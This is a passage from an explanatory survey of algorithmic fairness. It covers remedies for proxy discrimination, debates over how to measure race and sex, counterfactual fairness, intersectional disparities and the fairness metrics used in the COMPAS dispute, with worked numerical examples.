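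The simplest remedy is to delete the proxy. Yang and Dobbie reviewed eight prediction tools used in US policing, bail, sentencing and parole. None used race, and three also left out some inputs that correlate with it, such as education or neighbourhood. But all eight kept information about the current offence or criminal history, which also correlates with race. Yang and Dobbie found no clear principle behind these choices. Deleting every correlated input would be consistent but leave little to predict with.

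Sharma tries to keep part of the proxy. For example, if a long credit history reveals that an applicant is old, a lender might cap the recorded length at some number of years. This would remove the values that identify older applicants but keep the difference between short and medium histories. Sharma's *adjuster*, a small model, does something similar automatically by using a person's other inputs to calculate a correction to the proxy. In training, it is penalised for large corrections and for leaving any range of the proxy's values in which the protected group makes up a high share of people. It needs data on group membership in training but not when new applicants are scored.

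In simulations, adjustment cut the highest group share by 35% to 72%, and every flagged input then passed the test. Inputs that had been strong predictors kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy they had added. Sharma also tried the method on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicts who earns over $50,000. People classed as "some other race" made up 12% of the data but about 29% of those without a high-school diploma. That was enough to flag education, but only at B = 3. One moderate setting of the adjuster lowered the 29% to about 16% and kept roughly three quarters of the accuracy that education added. Adding enough random noise to hide the group equally well made education useless as a predictor.

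Removing education altogether lowered the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887, so little predictive performance was at stake in that test. Sharma measures how well the adjusted input reveals the group and how well the model predicts, but not how many members of each group would get a favourable decision. The other inputs remain in the model and may together still reveal the group.

### Training with the attribute and averaging it out

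*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a method that removes proxy effects and predicts better than a model without the contentious inputs. The firm trains the model with the protected attribute included, so the other inputs don't act as proxies for it. When the model scores people, it uses the population average of the attribute for everyone instead of each person's actual group.

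In symbols, let m(x, a) be the expected outcome for someone with inputs x in group a. A model trained without the attribute predicts

Σₐ m(x, a) · P(A = a | X = x),

which weights the groups by how likely this person is to belong to each. The corrected prediction is

Σₐ m(x, a) · P(A = a),

which uses the same weights for everyone. Abootalebi and colleagues credit this general version to later work on insurance by Lindholm and colleagues.

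In the bank example, each group gets a weight of one half and the predicted risk is 15% in both postcodes. Deleting the postcode would have had the same effect, because it had no influence of its own on risk. Now suppose that living in North adds 4 percentage points to anyone's risk. The true rates in North become 24% for group A and 14% for group B, and those in South stay at 20% and 10%.

| Method | Prediction in North | Prediction in South |
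|---|---|---|
| Postcode without group membership | 22% | 12% |
| Postcode deleted | 17% | 17% |
| Trained with group membership, then averaged | 19% | 15% |

Averaging keeps the real 4-point difference and removes the 6 points that came from group membership, but it makes the predictions wrong for both groups. In North, the bank now expects 19% of group A to default when 24% will, and 19% of group B when 14% will. If it charges interest according to risk, group B partly pays for group A's defaults. Some people would call that fair, but the bank's shareholders and the borrowers in group B may not.

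The method also leaves results unequal. In Yang and Dobbie's example, a model that excludes race predicts an average risk of 67% for Black defendants and 32% for White defendants. After averaging, the figures are 64% and 37%. Most of the gap remains because a larger share of the Black defendants have a criminal record. If some of those records exist only because police arrest Black people more readily, the method leaves that bias in place.

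Pope and Sydnor classed inputs as socially acceptable, unacceptable or contentious. Yang and Dobbie reject this step and correct for all inputs, because even seemingly acceptable ones can correlate strongly with race. As an alternative, they propose training the model on White defendants only and applying it to everybody. In their tests on New York City bail records, both approaches substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with commonly used algorithms.

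### Features stripped of group information

A more ambitious approach changes all the inputs at once. A program called an *encoder* turns each person's data into a new set of numbers, or *features*, that should reveal as little as possible about the person's group. One common technique trains a second program to guess the group from the features, and trains the encoder to make the second program fail. Any model built on these features would then be fair, whatever it predicted.

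*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a limit on what removing proxies can achieve. For every model built on a set of features to be fair in the paper's sense, the features must have the same distribution in both groups (*independence*), and also the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome (*separation*). If the groups' base rates differ, features that meet both conditions contain no information about the outcome.

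The proof is short. Let F be the features, and let pₐ and p_b be the base rates of the two groups. Under separation, how common a value f is depends only on the outcome, so for group a

P(F = f | A = a) = pₐ · P(F = f | Y = 1) + (1 − pₐ) · P(F = f | Y = 0).

The same equation holds for group b, with p_b in place of pₐ. Subtracting one from the other gives

P(F = f | A = a) − P(F = f | A = b) = (pₐ − p_b) · [P(F = f | Y = 1) − P(F = f | Y = 0)].

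Independence makes the left side zero. Since pₐ and p_b differ, the bracket must also be zero. The value f is then equally common among people with and without the outcome, so it doesn't help predict the outcome.

For example, suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B default. In both groups, a yes-or-no feature is "yes" for 60% of defaulters and 20% of everyone else. The feature is therefore "yes" for 28% of group A (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%) and 24% of group B. This 4-point difference exists only because a larger share of group A defaults. To remove it while preserving separation, the encoder would have to make the feature equally common among defaulters and others.

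Features that meet only one of the conditions can still be useful, as can features that come close to meeting both. Smola and Smola show that

predictive signal ≤ (departure from independence + departure from separation) / |pₐ − p_b|.

For a yes-or-no feature, the signal is the difference between how common "yes" is among people with and without the outcome. In the example it is 0.40, which is exactly the limit (0.04 / 0.10). If the base rates were 30 points apart, the same signal would require a 12-point difference between the groups. Removing group information therefore loses the least signal where the groups' base rates were already similar.

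Smola and Smola tested three kinds of encoder on two income datasets and on records of US defendants. Most of the encoders kept far less signal than the limit allows. A simpler rule with separate, partly random thresholds for each group reached the limit when it met separation exactly, but using it requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

### Models that equalise results without seeing the attribute

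Many firms want more equal results without using race or sex in individual decisions. One way is to use the attribute in training to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, then withhold it when the model scores people. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) showed that this can make a model rely on irrelevant traits.

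Researchers invented an employer that had hired on work experience alone. The women averaged about 5 years of experience and the men 11, so the employer had hired more men. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring but was longer among women. The researchers then trained a model to equalise hiring rates without seeing applicants' sex, and it did so by favouring long hair. Some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule, and some long-haired men with little experience gained them.

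A real hiring model would not use hair length, so Lipton and colleagues repeated the test on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers added bias to the data by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The remaining inputs predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The equalising method still changed 43 students from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other data resembled men's.

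*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes the incentives this creates. The method favoured applicants in fields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A policy meant to help women would harm those who applied to work on machine learning, and it could reinforce the gender divide between fields.

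### Should a system use the attribute openly?

Lipton and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who wants more equal selection rates would do better to use the attribute directly. The model estimates each person's probability of success as accurately as possible, and the decision-maker sets a separate threshold for each group. To close a gap with the least loss of accuracy, the decision-maker admits the strongest rejected candidates from the disadvantaged group or turns away the weakest admitted candidates from the other. Lipton and colleagues prove that no method blind to the attribute can be more accurate at the same selection rates. If the other inputs reveal the group completely, a blind model can match this accuracy, but only by reconstructing the attribute. If they reveal it partly, the model makes mistakes like those in the hair-length example.

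Separate thresholds also keep candidates in order of merit within each group and let the decision-maker guarantee that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a place. In the admissions data, the blind method could not raise the impact ratio above 0.776. Separate thresholds reached 0.783 at the same accuracy, and about 1.0 with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. They are also easier to debate in public than a setting hidden in a training program.

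One objection to using different thresholds for different groups is that two people with the same chance of success can get different decisions because of their sex or race. Lipton and colleagues accept that this may itself be discrimination in some settings. They mention Asian students in the United States, who are over-represented in higher education and also discriminated against there. A later section discusses whether the law permits such thresholds. Their proof assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, which is least likely when groups are small or records are biased.

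Openly using a protected attribute can also hurt the group it is supposed to protect. In Yang and Dobbie's example, adding race as an ordinary input raises the average predicted risk for Black defendants from 67% to 80% and lowers it for White defendants from 32% to 20%. The case for separate thresholds therefore depends on the decision-maker wanting to narrow the gap, because one who wants only accuracy could use the same information to widen it.

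Some people object to the open use of race even where it improves predictions. Virginia's sentencing commission found that race strongly predicted reoffending but left it out of its risk tool, accepting some loss of accuracy. The commission reasoned that race was "standing in" for things it could not measure, such as poverty and poor schools. Alexander and Cole, legal scholars whom Tschantz cites, add that openly using a sensitive attribute can reinforce negative attitudes towards a group in a way that hidden proxies do not.

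All of these remedies except deleting inputs need data on who belongs to which group. Many firms don't collect this data, some because they fear that holding it will look like intent to discriminate. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require firms to collect and disclose it.

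## Can race, sex or disability be captured by a variable in a model?

Most of the tests and remedies described so far need a column that lists each person's protected attribute, written A. Analysts usually treat each entry as a plain fact about the person, like a date of birth, but critics doubt that it is one. The entry may be wrong, or the column may combine several different things that are all called race, sex or disability. The most radical critics argue that the attribute consists partly of social arrangements, such as where people live and how the police treat them, so no entry about one person could contain it.

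### What official records contain

The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores for Black and White defendants, using records from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. For *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked one of ProPublica's reporters how the county had decided who was Black and who was White, but he did not know. Some police forces ask people their race, some copy it from other state records and some rely on an officer's impression. A person's recorded race can differ from one record to another within a single jurisdiction.

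Official racial classifications also change. The US census began asking people to identify their own race in 1960; before that, interviewers classified them. A 1977 federal directive set five groups for all government agencies. A 1997 revision separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, made "Hispanic" an ethnicity instead of a race, and let people choose more than one race. The Broward County records still list "Hispanic" as a race. Often race is not recorded at all, as with most pymetrics applicants.

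Random errors in recording people's group make a disparity look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a system selects 60% of one and 40% of the other. If a random tenth of each group is recorded as belonging to the other, the recorded rates are 58% and 42%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.72.

Other errors can exaggerate a disparity. Hanna and colleagues cite survey research finding that people who had gained income were more likely to "lighten" their reported race, and people who had lost a job or gone to prison were more likely to "darken" it. A dataset that records race after an arrest may therefore show a stronger link between race and arrest than one that records race beforehand.

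### One column, several meanings

Better record-keeping would reduce these errors, but only if there is a single right answer to record. Hanna and colleagues adopt the sociologist Roth's classification of several things that a column headed "race" might contain.

| What the column might record | How researchers collect it | What it is useful for studying |
|---|---|---|
| The group a person feels part of | An open question | Voting, social networks |
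| The box a person ticks on a form | A question with fixed options | Population change, rates of disease |
| What other people take the person to be | An interviewer's judgement | Discrimination, segregation |
| What the person thinks others take them to be | A question about other people's assumptions | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical appearance, such as skin colour | An interviewer's judgement or a colour scale | Discrimination, treatment by courts and clinics |

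A person's own racial identity, the race recorded on a form and the race other people perceive can all differ. A woman may think of herself as Afro-Latina and tick "Hispanic" on a form, while a landlord sees her as Black. An auditor checking whether the landlord discriminates needs to know how the landlord sees her, but will usually have only the form. The choice of measure affects the results. Hanna and colleagues describe a study by Howell and Emerson that compared five ways of measuring race, each of which gave a different picture of inequality.

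Ancestry and legal status are other ways to define race. US law restricted naturalisation to "free white" persons from 1790, and racial limits lasted until 1952. Lawyers therefore argued over which immigrants were white. Some Native American tribes still decide membership by "blood quantum", a recorded fraction of ancestry.

Sex and disability pose similar measurement problems. A column headed "sex" may refer to someone's chromosomes, the sex on their legal documents or how other people treat them. "Disabled" covers both wheelchair users and people with dyslexia, and someone can qualify for a disability benefit without describing themselves as disabled.

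A model can therefore predict a label very accurately without capturing everything the label's name refers to. The networks that recognised race from X-rays predicted the race that patients had reported. Their high AUCs show that the images contain enough information to reproduce the patients' answers, but not whether the predictions would match the race a landlord or a police officer would assign to them. The networks also need not represent anything about how a society treats these people. Proxy capacity always depends on which label the analyst uses. But a model can do harm without capturing race in this wider sense, as the bank's use of postcodes showed.

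### When the correlates are part of the category

Collecting several measures of race or sex would deal with much of this. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a problem that more measures could not solve, starting with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the early 1970s, the university admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate schools and 35% of the women. The overall gap arose because women were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Within departments the gap vanished, and women sometimes did slightly better.

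Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, represents such cases with a *causal diagram*. Arrows run from sex to department, from department to admission, and directly from sex to admission. In equations:

department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department).

An analyst can then ask what would happen if everyone applied to mathematics and only the sex on the form changed. The answer is the direct effect of sex, which Pearl treats as the discriminatory part. This works only if the arrows are *modular*, meaning that someone could change one of them without changing anything else.

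Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex does not work like this, using an analogy with Catholicism. A Catholic can stop going to Mass and still be a Catholic, but if no Catholic had ever gone to Mass or recognised a pope, Catholicism would be a different thing. Mass and the papacy partly make Catholicism what it is, rather than being effects of it. Philosophers call this relation *constitutive*, as opposed to causal. In the same way, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it.

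Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that, in the same way, the idea that "math is a male-y thing" is part of what sex means in our society. Removing the arrow from sex to department would describe a world where being a woman meant something else. On this *constructivist* view, segregated housing, unequal schooling and heavier policing are part of what it is to be Black in the United States. Hanna and colleagues likewise describe race as a property of institutions and relationships, and object to treating it as a fixed trait.

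Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main argument compares sex with earlobe type. A university that rejected applicants for having attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but few people would consider this as serious as sex discrimination. They would if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it. So the social pattern that the diagram shows as an effect of sex is also what makes it wrong to reject people for their sex.

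That is a good explanation of why some traits deserve protection and others do not, but it may not settle what sex is. Someone could accept that women need protection because of how society treats them and still define "woman" without mentioning that treatment.

### What this does to the idea of a proxy

Calling an input a proxy for a protected attribute assumes that the two are separate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is the same mistake they find in causal diagrams. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of being Black, a lender that uses the postcode is acting directly on part of the applicant's race.

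This changes the meaning of β, the postcode's own effect in the formula w = β + γδ, but not the arithmetic. In one version of the bank example, living in North added 4 percentage points to anyone's risk, and Pope and Sydnor's averaging method kept those points as a real difference between places. If being confined to North is part of what it is to belong to group A, those 4 points are also part of the group's disadvantage. It also becomes harder to distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge.

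The constructivist view gives a lender little practical guidance. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not say how to decide which correlates of a category are parts of it and which are merely correlated with it. The gene variant for sickle cell anaemia, for example, is more common in some racial groups, but that alone hardly makes it part of their social position. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also do not think that acting on a part of a category is always wrong, since showing that it is wrong requires a separate moral argument. They propose diagrams that show what makes up a category, but leave open which algorithms would then count as fair.

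### One applicant with a different race

Critics of causal diagrams often have one use of them in mind. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a model *counterfactually fair* if it would have given a person the same prediction had that person belonged to another group. With S for the score, X for the other inputs and U for background factors that none of the observed inputs cause, the condition is

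P(S_{A←a}(U) = s | X = x, A = a) = P(S_{A←a′}(U) = s | X = x, A = a)

for every score s and every other group a′. The left side describes the score of a person with inputs x in group a. The right side describes the score the same person would get if something had set their group to a′ instead, with all the consequences that follow in the causal model.

Suppose a law school assumes that unequal schooling lowers the test score of every Black applicant by 8 points (the numbers are invented):

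test score = 160 − 8A + U,

where A is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for White applicants, and U averages zero in both groups. A Black applicant has scored 155. The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the applicant's background factors from the actual record: 155 = 160 − 8 + U, so U = 3.
2. Change A from 1 to 0.
3. Recalculate the test score with the same U: 160 + 3 = 163.

A model that ranks applicants by test score is not counterfactually fair, because it would rank this applicant differently with a score of 155 than with 163. A model that uses only U is counterfactually fair, because U is 3 in both cases. It would also rank this applicant above a White applicant who scored 155, whose U is −5.

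Here the test score changes along with race, because the model treats the score as partly a result of race. Swapping the name on a résumé, by contrast, leaves everything else on the page the same.

Kusner and colleagues tried the idea on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and entrance test scores. They believed that race and sex affected all the grades and scores, so they could not use the earlier grades or test scores directly. One of their models inferred a hidden quantity called "knowledge", and another used the part of each earlier grade and test score that race and sex did not explain. The typical prediction error rose from 0.873 with every input included to 0.929 for the first model and 0.918 for the second.

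The result for an individual depends on assumptions that no data can check, because nobody can observe the same applicant as both Black and White. The equation above assumes that an applicant 3 points above the Black average would also be 3 points above the White average. If scores in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, the applicant's expected score as a White person is 160 + 3ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a person's scores as Black and as White. That gives 163 if ρ is 1 and 160 if ρ is 0. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, notes that even an experiment could not distinguish between such models. Silva also co-wrote the 2017 paper, which states that such assumptions are generally impossible to falsify.

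### How close this comes to equal selection rates

Although counterfactual fairness seems to be about individuals, in simple cases it has the same effect as independence (also called demographic parity), a much older standard under which each group has the same distribution of scores or decisions. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, prove that a counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity if the background factors (U) are independent of group membership. If U has the same distribution among Black and White applicants, so does any prediction made from U alone. For example, a law school that admitted everyone with a U above zero would admit about half of each group.

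Rosenblatt and Witter also argue for the converse, that any model that satisfies independence is counterfactually fair. They treat the model's output as the background factor U, so a prediction equal to U does not change when A changes. Silva replies that calling a number U does not make it a cause of anything. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and the law school ranks people by how many standard deviations they are from their own group's average. Our applicant, who is 3 points above average, gets 3 / 10 = 0.3. These rankings satisfy independence whatever ρ is. But if ρ is 0, the same person's expected result as a White applicant is 0, so the model is not counterfactually fair.

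The first result has exceptions too. Childhood poverty can make a disability more likely. A counterfactually fair model may use that poverty as an input, because the disability did not cause it, and disabled applicants may then get lower scores on average. In simpler cases the result holds, but it can have awkward consequences. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that a counterfactually fair admissions process at Berkeley would have to admit men and women at the same overall rate. Berkeley would fail that test, even though its departments admitted women at about the same rate as men. Later versions of the idea let analysts exempt some routes from sex to admission, such as the choice of department. Someone then has to decide which routes are acceptable, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argued that the choice of department is not obviously one of them.

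Equal results for groups also do not determine which members benefit. In Rosenblatt and Witter's own tests on law students, rescaling predictions within each group satisfied independence with a slightly smaller error (about 0.92) than the model based on "knowledge" (about 0.94). But the two approaches ranked a sample of 40 Black men very differently, so someone near the cut-off could be admitted under one and not the other.

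Silva discusses an imaginary law school applicant whose disability halves the time available for study, and who gets the same score as an applicant without one. If nobody would score worse without the disability, a model that rewards what people could have scored with or without it will rank the disabled applicant at least as high as the other. But the disability will still be there during the degree, so the applicant may be less likely to finish than someone ranked equally. Silva thinks institutions should then bear more of the burden of failure, for example by making it easy to transfer to a course that suits the student better.

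### What it would mean for Nora not to be Latina

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, question whether the comparison makes sense. They consider the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." To judge whether it is true, we have to imagine a world as similar to ours as possible, except that Nora is not Latina. Many worlds could fit that description. Nora might have the same parents but look different, or have different parents and another childhood. She might or might not speak Spanish, live on the same street or have gone to the same school. The university might admit her in one of these worlds and reject her in another, and the idea of similarity does not determine which world is the right one to use.

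Kasirzadeh and Smart then ask which theories of race allow the comparison. Sceptics about race deny that races exist, so on their view there is nothing to change. Constructivists understand race as a position in a social hierarchy, which Kasirzadeh and Smart do not think an analyst can change in one person while keeping the rest of that person's life the same. The remaining view is that race is a biological trait, such as skin colour, which they reject as scientifically outdated. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on an incoherent theory of race. They want designers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted and which similar worlds they chose for the comparison, but they do not call for a ban.

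Counterfactual fairness holds constant only what race does not cause, which is why the test score also changed in the law school example. Part of Kasirzadeh and Smart's criticism is therefore mistaken, because they describe the method as changing a person's race while everything else about the person stays the same. The objection about similar worlds still applies in another form, because a designer using the method must say which facts about Nora her ethnicity caused, and no dataset contains the answer.

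### Replies from causal inference

One reply, from Greiner and Rubin, avoids imagining Nora as a different person by defining the effect of race as an effect on the person who makes the decision. The question is then how an admissions officer would respond to files that belong to different people or carry different signals of race. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning names to otherwise identical applications, as Gao, Jiang and Yan did with language models. Kusner and colleagues accept that such experiments change one aspect of race, "race perception". Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people don't agree on what race is, so there is no agreed perception of it to change.

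That objection seems too strong for an experiment with names. If an employer rejects applicants with Black-sounding names more often, it has treated people differently because of what the names suggested, whatever race ultimately is. The method's main limitation is its narrow scope. A researcher using it would find nothing wrong with the bank that used only postcodes, because the bank's model never received a signal labelled "group A" that the researcher could change.

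Sen and Wasow's approach lets researchers study more than names. They describe race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which researchers can vary one at a time. Hofmann and colleagues' experiment varies one of these elements, dialect, by using matched tweets. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's Catholic example suggests a limit to this approach. Even if one Catholic rejects the pope's authority, the papacy is still associated with Catholicism. Likewise, an employer may hear a White speaker's use of African American English as a sign of race, so the experiment has not isolated dialect from race.

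Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report that Pearl rejects the claim that race and sex can't be causes because nobody can change them. In his view, something can be a cause even if people are physically unable to change it. The Moon, for example, causes tides even though nobody can move it. Kusner and colleagues add that "changing someone's race" can be shorthand for many smaller changes, each possible alone, even if nobody could make them all together. Silva also argues that even if race has many parts and nobody can change them all, it doesn't follow that no aspect of race is a cause.

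These arguments are convincing about feasibility, but Hu and Kohler-Hausmann question whether what remains after an analyst removes the social pattern from sex is still sex. They think it is like removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion whose behaviour reveals little about water.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that both sides wrongly assume that an effect of race must compare two people who are alike in every other way. Leavitt accepts the constructivist view that a racial category includes the social facts that tend to go with it. But societies decide who belongs to a category by actual or presumed descent, so a White person arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still White. An analyst can therefore vary neighbourhood and race separately or together.

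For one decision-maker, let y(1, v) be the response to a Black person whose other features are v, and y(0, v′) the response to a White person with features v′. Every comparison of the form

y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

is an effect of race, and v and v′ need not match. If they do match, averaging over people gives the *all-else-equal effect*. If v comes from the features typical of Black people and v′ from those typical of White people, the average is the *all-else-within-race effect*. Analysts can also hold some features fixed and let others vary.

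In the bank example, the effect of group membership depends on whether postcode is held fixed. The bank approves everyone in South and nobody in North, whatever their group. Two applicants from the same postcode therefore get the same decision, and the all-else-equal effect of group membership is zero. If postcode is allowed to vary with group, the effect is 60 percentage points, because the bank approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B.

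Real studies can also reach different findings in this way. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaign messages to see whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The voters showed no detectable preference when the candidates' other features were equal, but they did when those features varied with ethnicity. Leavitt also describes a study of French employers that compared a Muslim and a Christian applicant, both of Senegalese origin. This isolates religion, but the French debate is mostly about Muslims with North African roots and Christians with European roots, and the study included neither.

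This answers the claim that constructivists can't use causal methods at all, but it doesn't settle which comparison an analyst should make. If every input is allowed to vary with the group, the effect of race in a model like the bank's is just the gap in selection rates, including any part due to differences in repayment history. To exclude that part, someone has to decide which inputs to hold fixed, and statistical methods can't settle that choice. Pope and Sydnor faced the same decision when they sorted inputs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and so do analysts who exempt a route in a causal diagram.

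### Black women and other overlapping categories

Even if separate columns record race and sex perfectly, they can miss what happens to people who belong to two groups at once. The table shows hiring rates at two hypothetical firms, each with 100 applicants from each of four groups.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Firm 2 | 30% | 70% | 70% | 30% |

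Both firms hire half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the White applicants. Firm 2 might have a factory that hires mostly Black men and an office that hires mostly White women. An auditor who sees only separate totals for race and sex can't tell the firms apart.

A model that adds an effect of race to an effect of sex has the same blind spot, and would estimate 50% for everyone at Firm 2. An analyst who has both columns for every person can fix this by adding a term for the combination:

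hiring rate = 30 + 40 × Black + 40 × woman − 80 × Black × woman.

This matches all four rates. But it also shows that the effect of being Black at Firm 2 differs by sex. It is +40 points for men and −40 points for women, so an average of the two describes neither group. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) similarly argues that group metrics in general protect only the "average" member of a group.

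Constructivists would expect this. If being a woman partly consists in how society treats women, and society treats Black and White women differently, then being a Black woman is not the sum of two traits that mean the same for everybody. Hanna and colleagues cite the geographer Katherine McKittrick, who describes a "flattened geography" in which oppressed groups become interchangeable and the particular experience of Black women disappears. Adding a term for the combination to the model can reveal that Firm 2 hires few Black women, but someone has to look at the factory and the office to find out why. Including age and disability multiplies the combinations and leaves fewer people in each, which makes statistical testing harder.

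### Why critics still use the categories

None of these critics wants organisations to stop recording race. Hanna and colleagues insist that race has real effects even though societies invented it, and that data on it can reveal unequal treatment. Bommasani and colleagues, for instance, could find that some screening models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in particular jobs only because many applicants had reported their race by ticking a box, which is a crude measure but was good enough for this purpose.

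Benthall and Haynes propose replacing the official categories with race-like groups that a program infers from patterns such as residential segregation. Hanna and colleagues reply that groups based on housing may not suit a study of courts or schools, and that people would interpret the groups as races anyway. They recommend choosing the measure of race that fits the question, collecting more than one where possible, and publishing who assigned the categories and how.

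An auditor can sometimes find serious reasons to doubt a system's predictions without any data on race, by checking where its records came from. Hanna and colleagues cite a study by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 US jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems used data from periods when the authorities were investigating the police for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

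## What do fairness metrics measure?

Most fairness metrics begin with a table that sorts people by the outcome a system predicted for them and the outcome later recorded. The metrics differ in which parts of the table they compare across groups. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, the two sides used largely the same records but reached opposite conclusions about whether the tool was unfair to Black people.

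### COMPAS and the prediction table

The company Northpointe sold COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. The tool draws on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The questions cover education and employment but not race, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. Northpointe classes scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly in deciding whom to release before trial.

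In May 2016, *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the software was biased against Black people. The journalists explained their method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They used a public records request to get the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the records of the 11,757 people it had scored before trial. They matched names and dates of birth to court records up to April 2016. They counted a person as a reoffender if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding minor offences such as traffic violations.

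The journalists counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk", because Northpointe wrote in its guide that both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. The resulting table covered 7,214 people.

| | Low risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 2,681 (true negatives) | 1,282 (false positives) |
| New arrest | 1,216 (false negatives) | 2,035 (true positives) |

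"Positive" here only means that the tool predicted the event, however unwelcome the event is. Three rates come up constantly in debates about fairness:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of people without a new arrest who had a higher-risk label: 1,282 / (1,282 + 2,681) = 32%.
- The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low-risk label: 1,216 / (1,216 + 2,035) = 37%.
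- The *positive predictive value* is the share of people with a higher-risk label who had a new arrest: 2,035 / (2,035 + 1,282) = 61%.

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse, but they have different denominators. The false positive rate divides by a row total in the table, the number of people who did not reoffend, while the positive predictive value divides by a column total, the number of people labeled high risk.

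### Independence, separation and sufficiency

*Independence* requires the system to give each label equally often in every group. For any two groups a and b,

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b).

D = 1 is the favourable decision, which for COMPAS means a low-risk label. The criterion uses only the column totals, not what people went on to do. Rejected applicants or a civil rights organisation might use it to support a complaint that a system turns away too many members of a group. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of it.

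*Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) sets out the usual arguments for and against independence. If the groups' base rates differ, even a perfectly accurate system fails the test, and it seems odd to call perfect predictions unfair. But the base rates may differ because the records are biased against one group. Independence is also easy to satisfy badly, since an employer could interview equal shares of men and women while choosing the men carefully and the women at random.

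*Separation* requires equal treatment among people with the same actual outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For a yes-or-no label, this means that both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A defendant who was labeled higher-risk and then committed no crime might complain that, among people who commit no crime, one race gets that label more often. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that such people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". For numerical scores, they use a weaker condition, which requires only that people with the same outcome have the same average score in both groups.

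*Sufficiency* requires a given label to go with the same rate of actual outcomes in every group:

P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = b), for d = 0 and d = 1.

This matters most to the person who uses the prediction. A judge sees a defendant's score but can't yet know whether the defendant will reoffend. If the same score meant a higher risk in one group, Kleinberg and colleagues argue, the judge would have a reason to treat people with that score differently by group. Members of a group whose scores overstate its risk could also complain. The earlier bank model that used only postcode fails sufficiency because it gave everyone in North the same score, although the risk there was lower for group B than for group A.

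All three criteria also apply to scores, with S in place of D. *Calibration within groups* is stricter than sufficiency because it also requires the score to equal the true rate. In each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.30 must have the outcome. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so the argument about COMPAS was over whether a given score meant the same thing for everyone.

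### Both sides of the COMPAS dispute

ProPublica published its counts separately for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

These eight numbers are enough to check all three criteria.

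| Measure | Criterion | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk label, among everyone | Independence | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | Separation | 45% | 23% |
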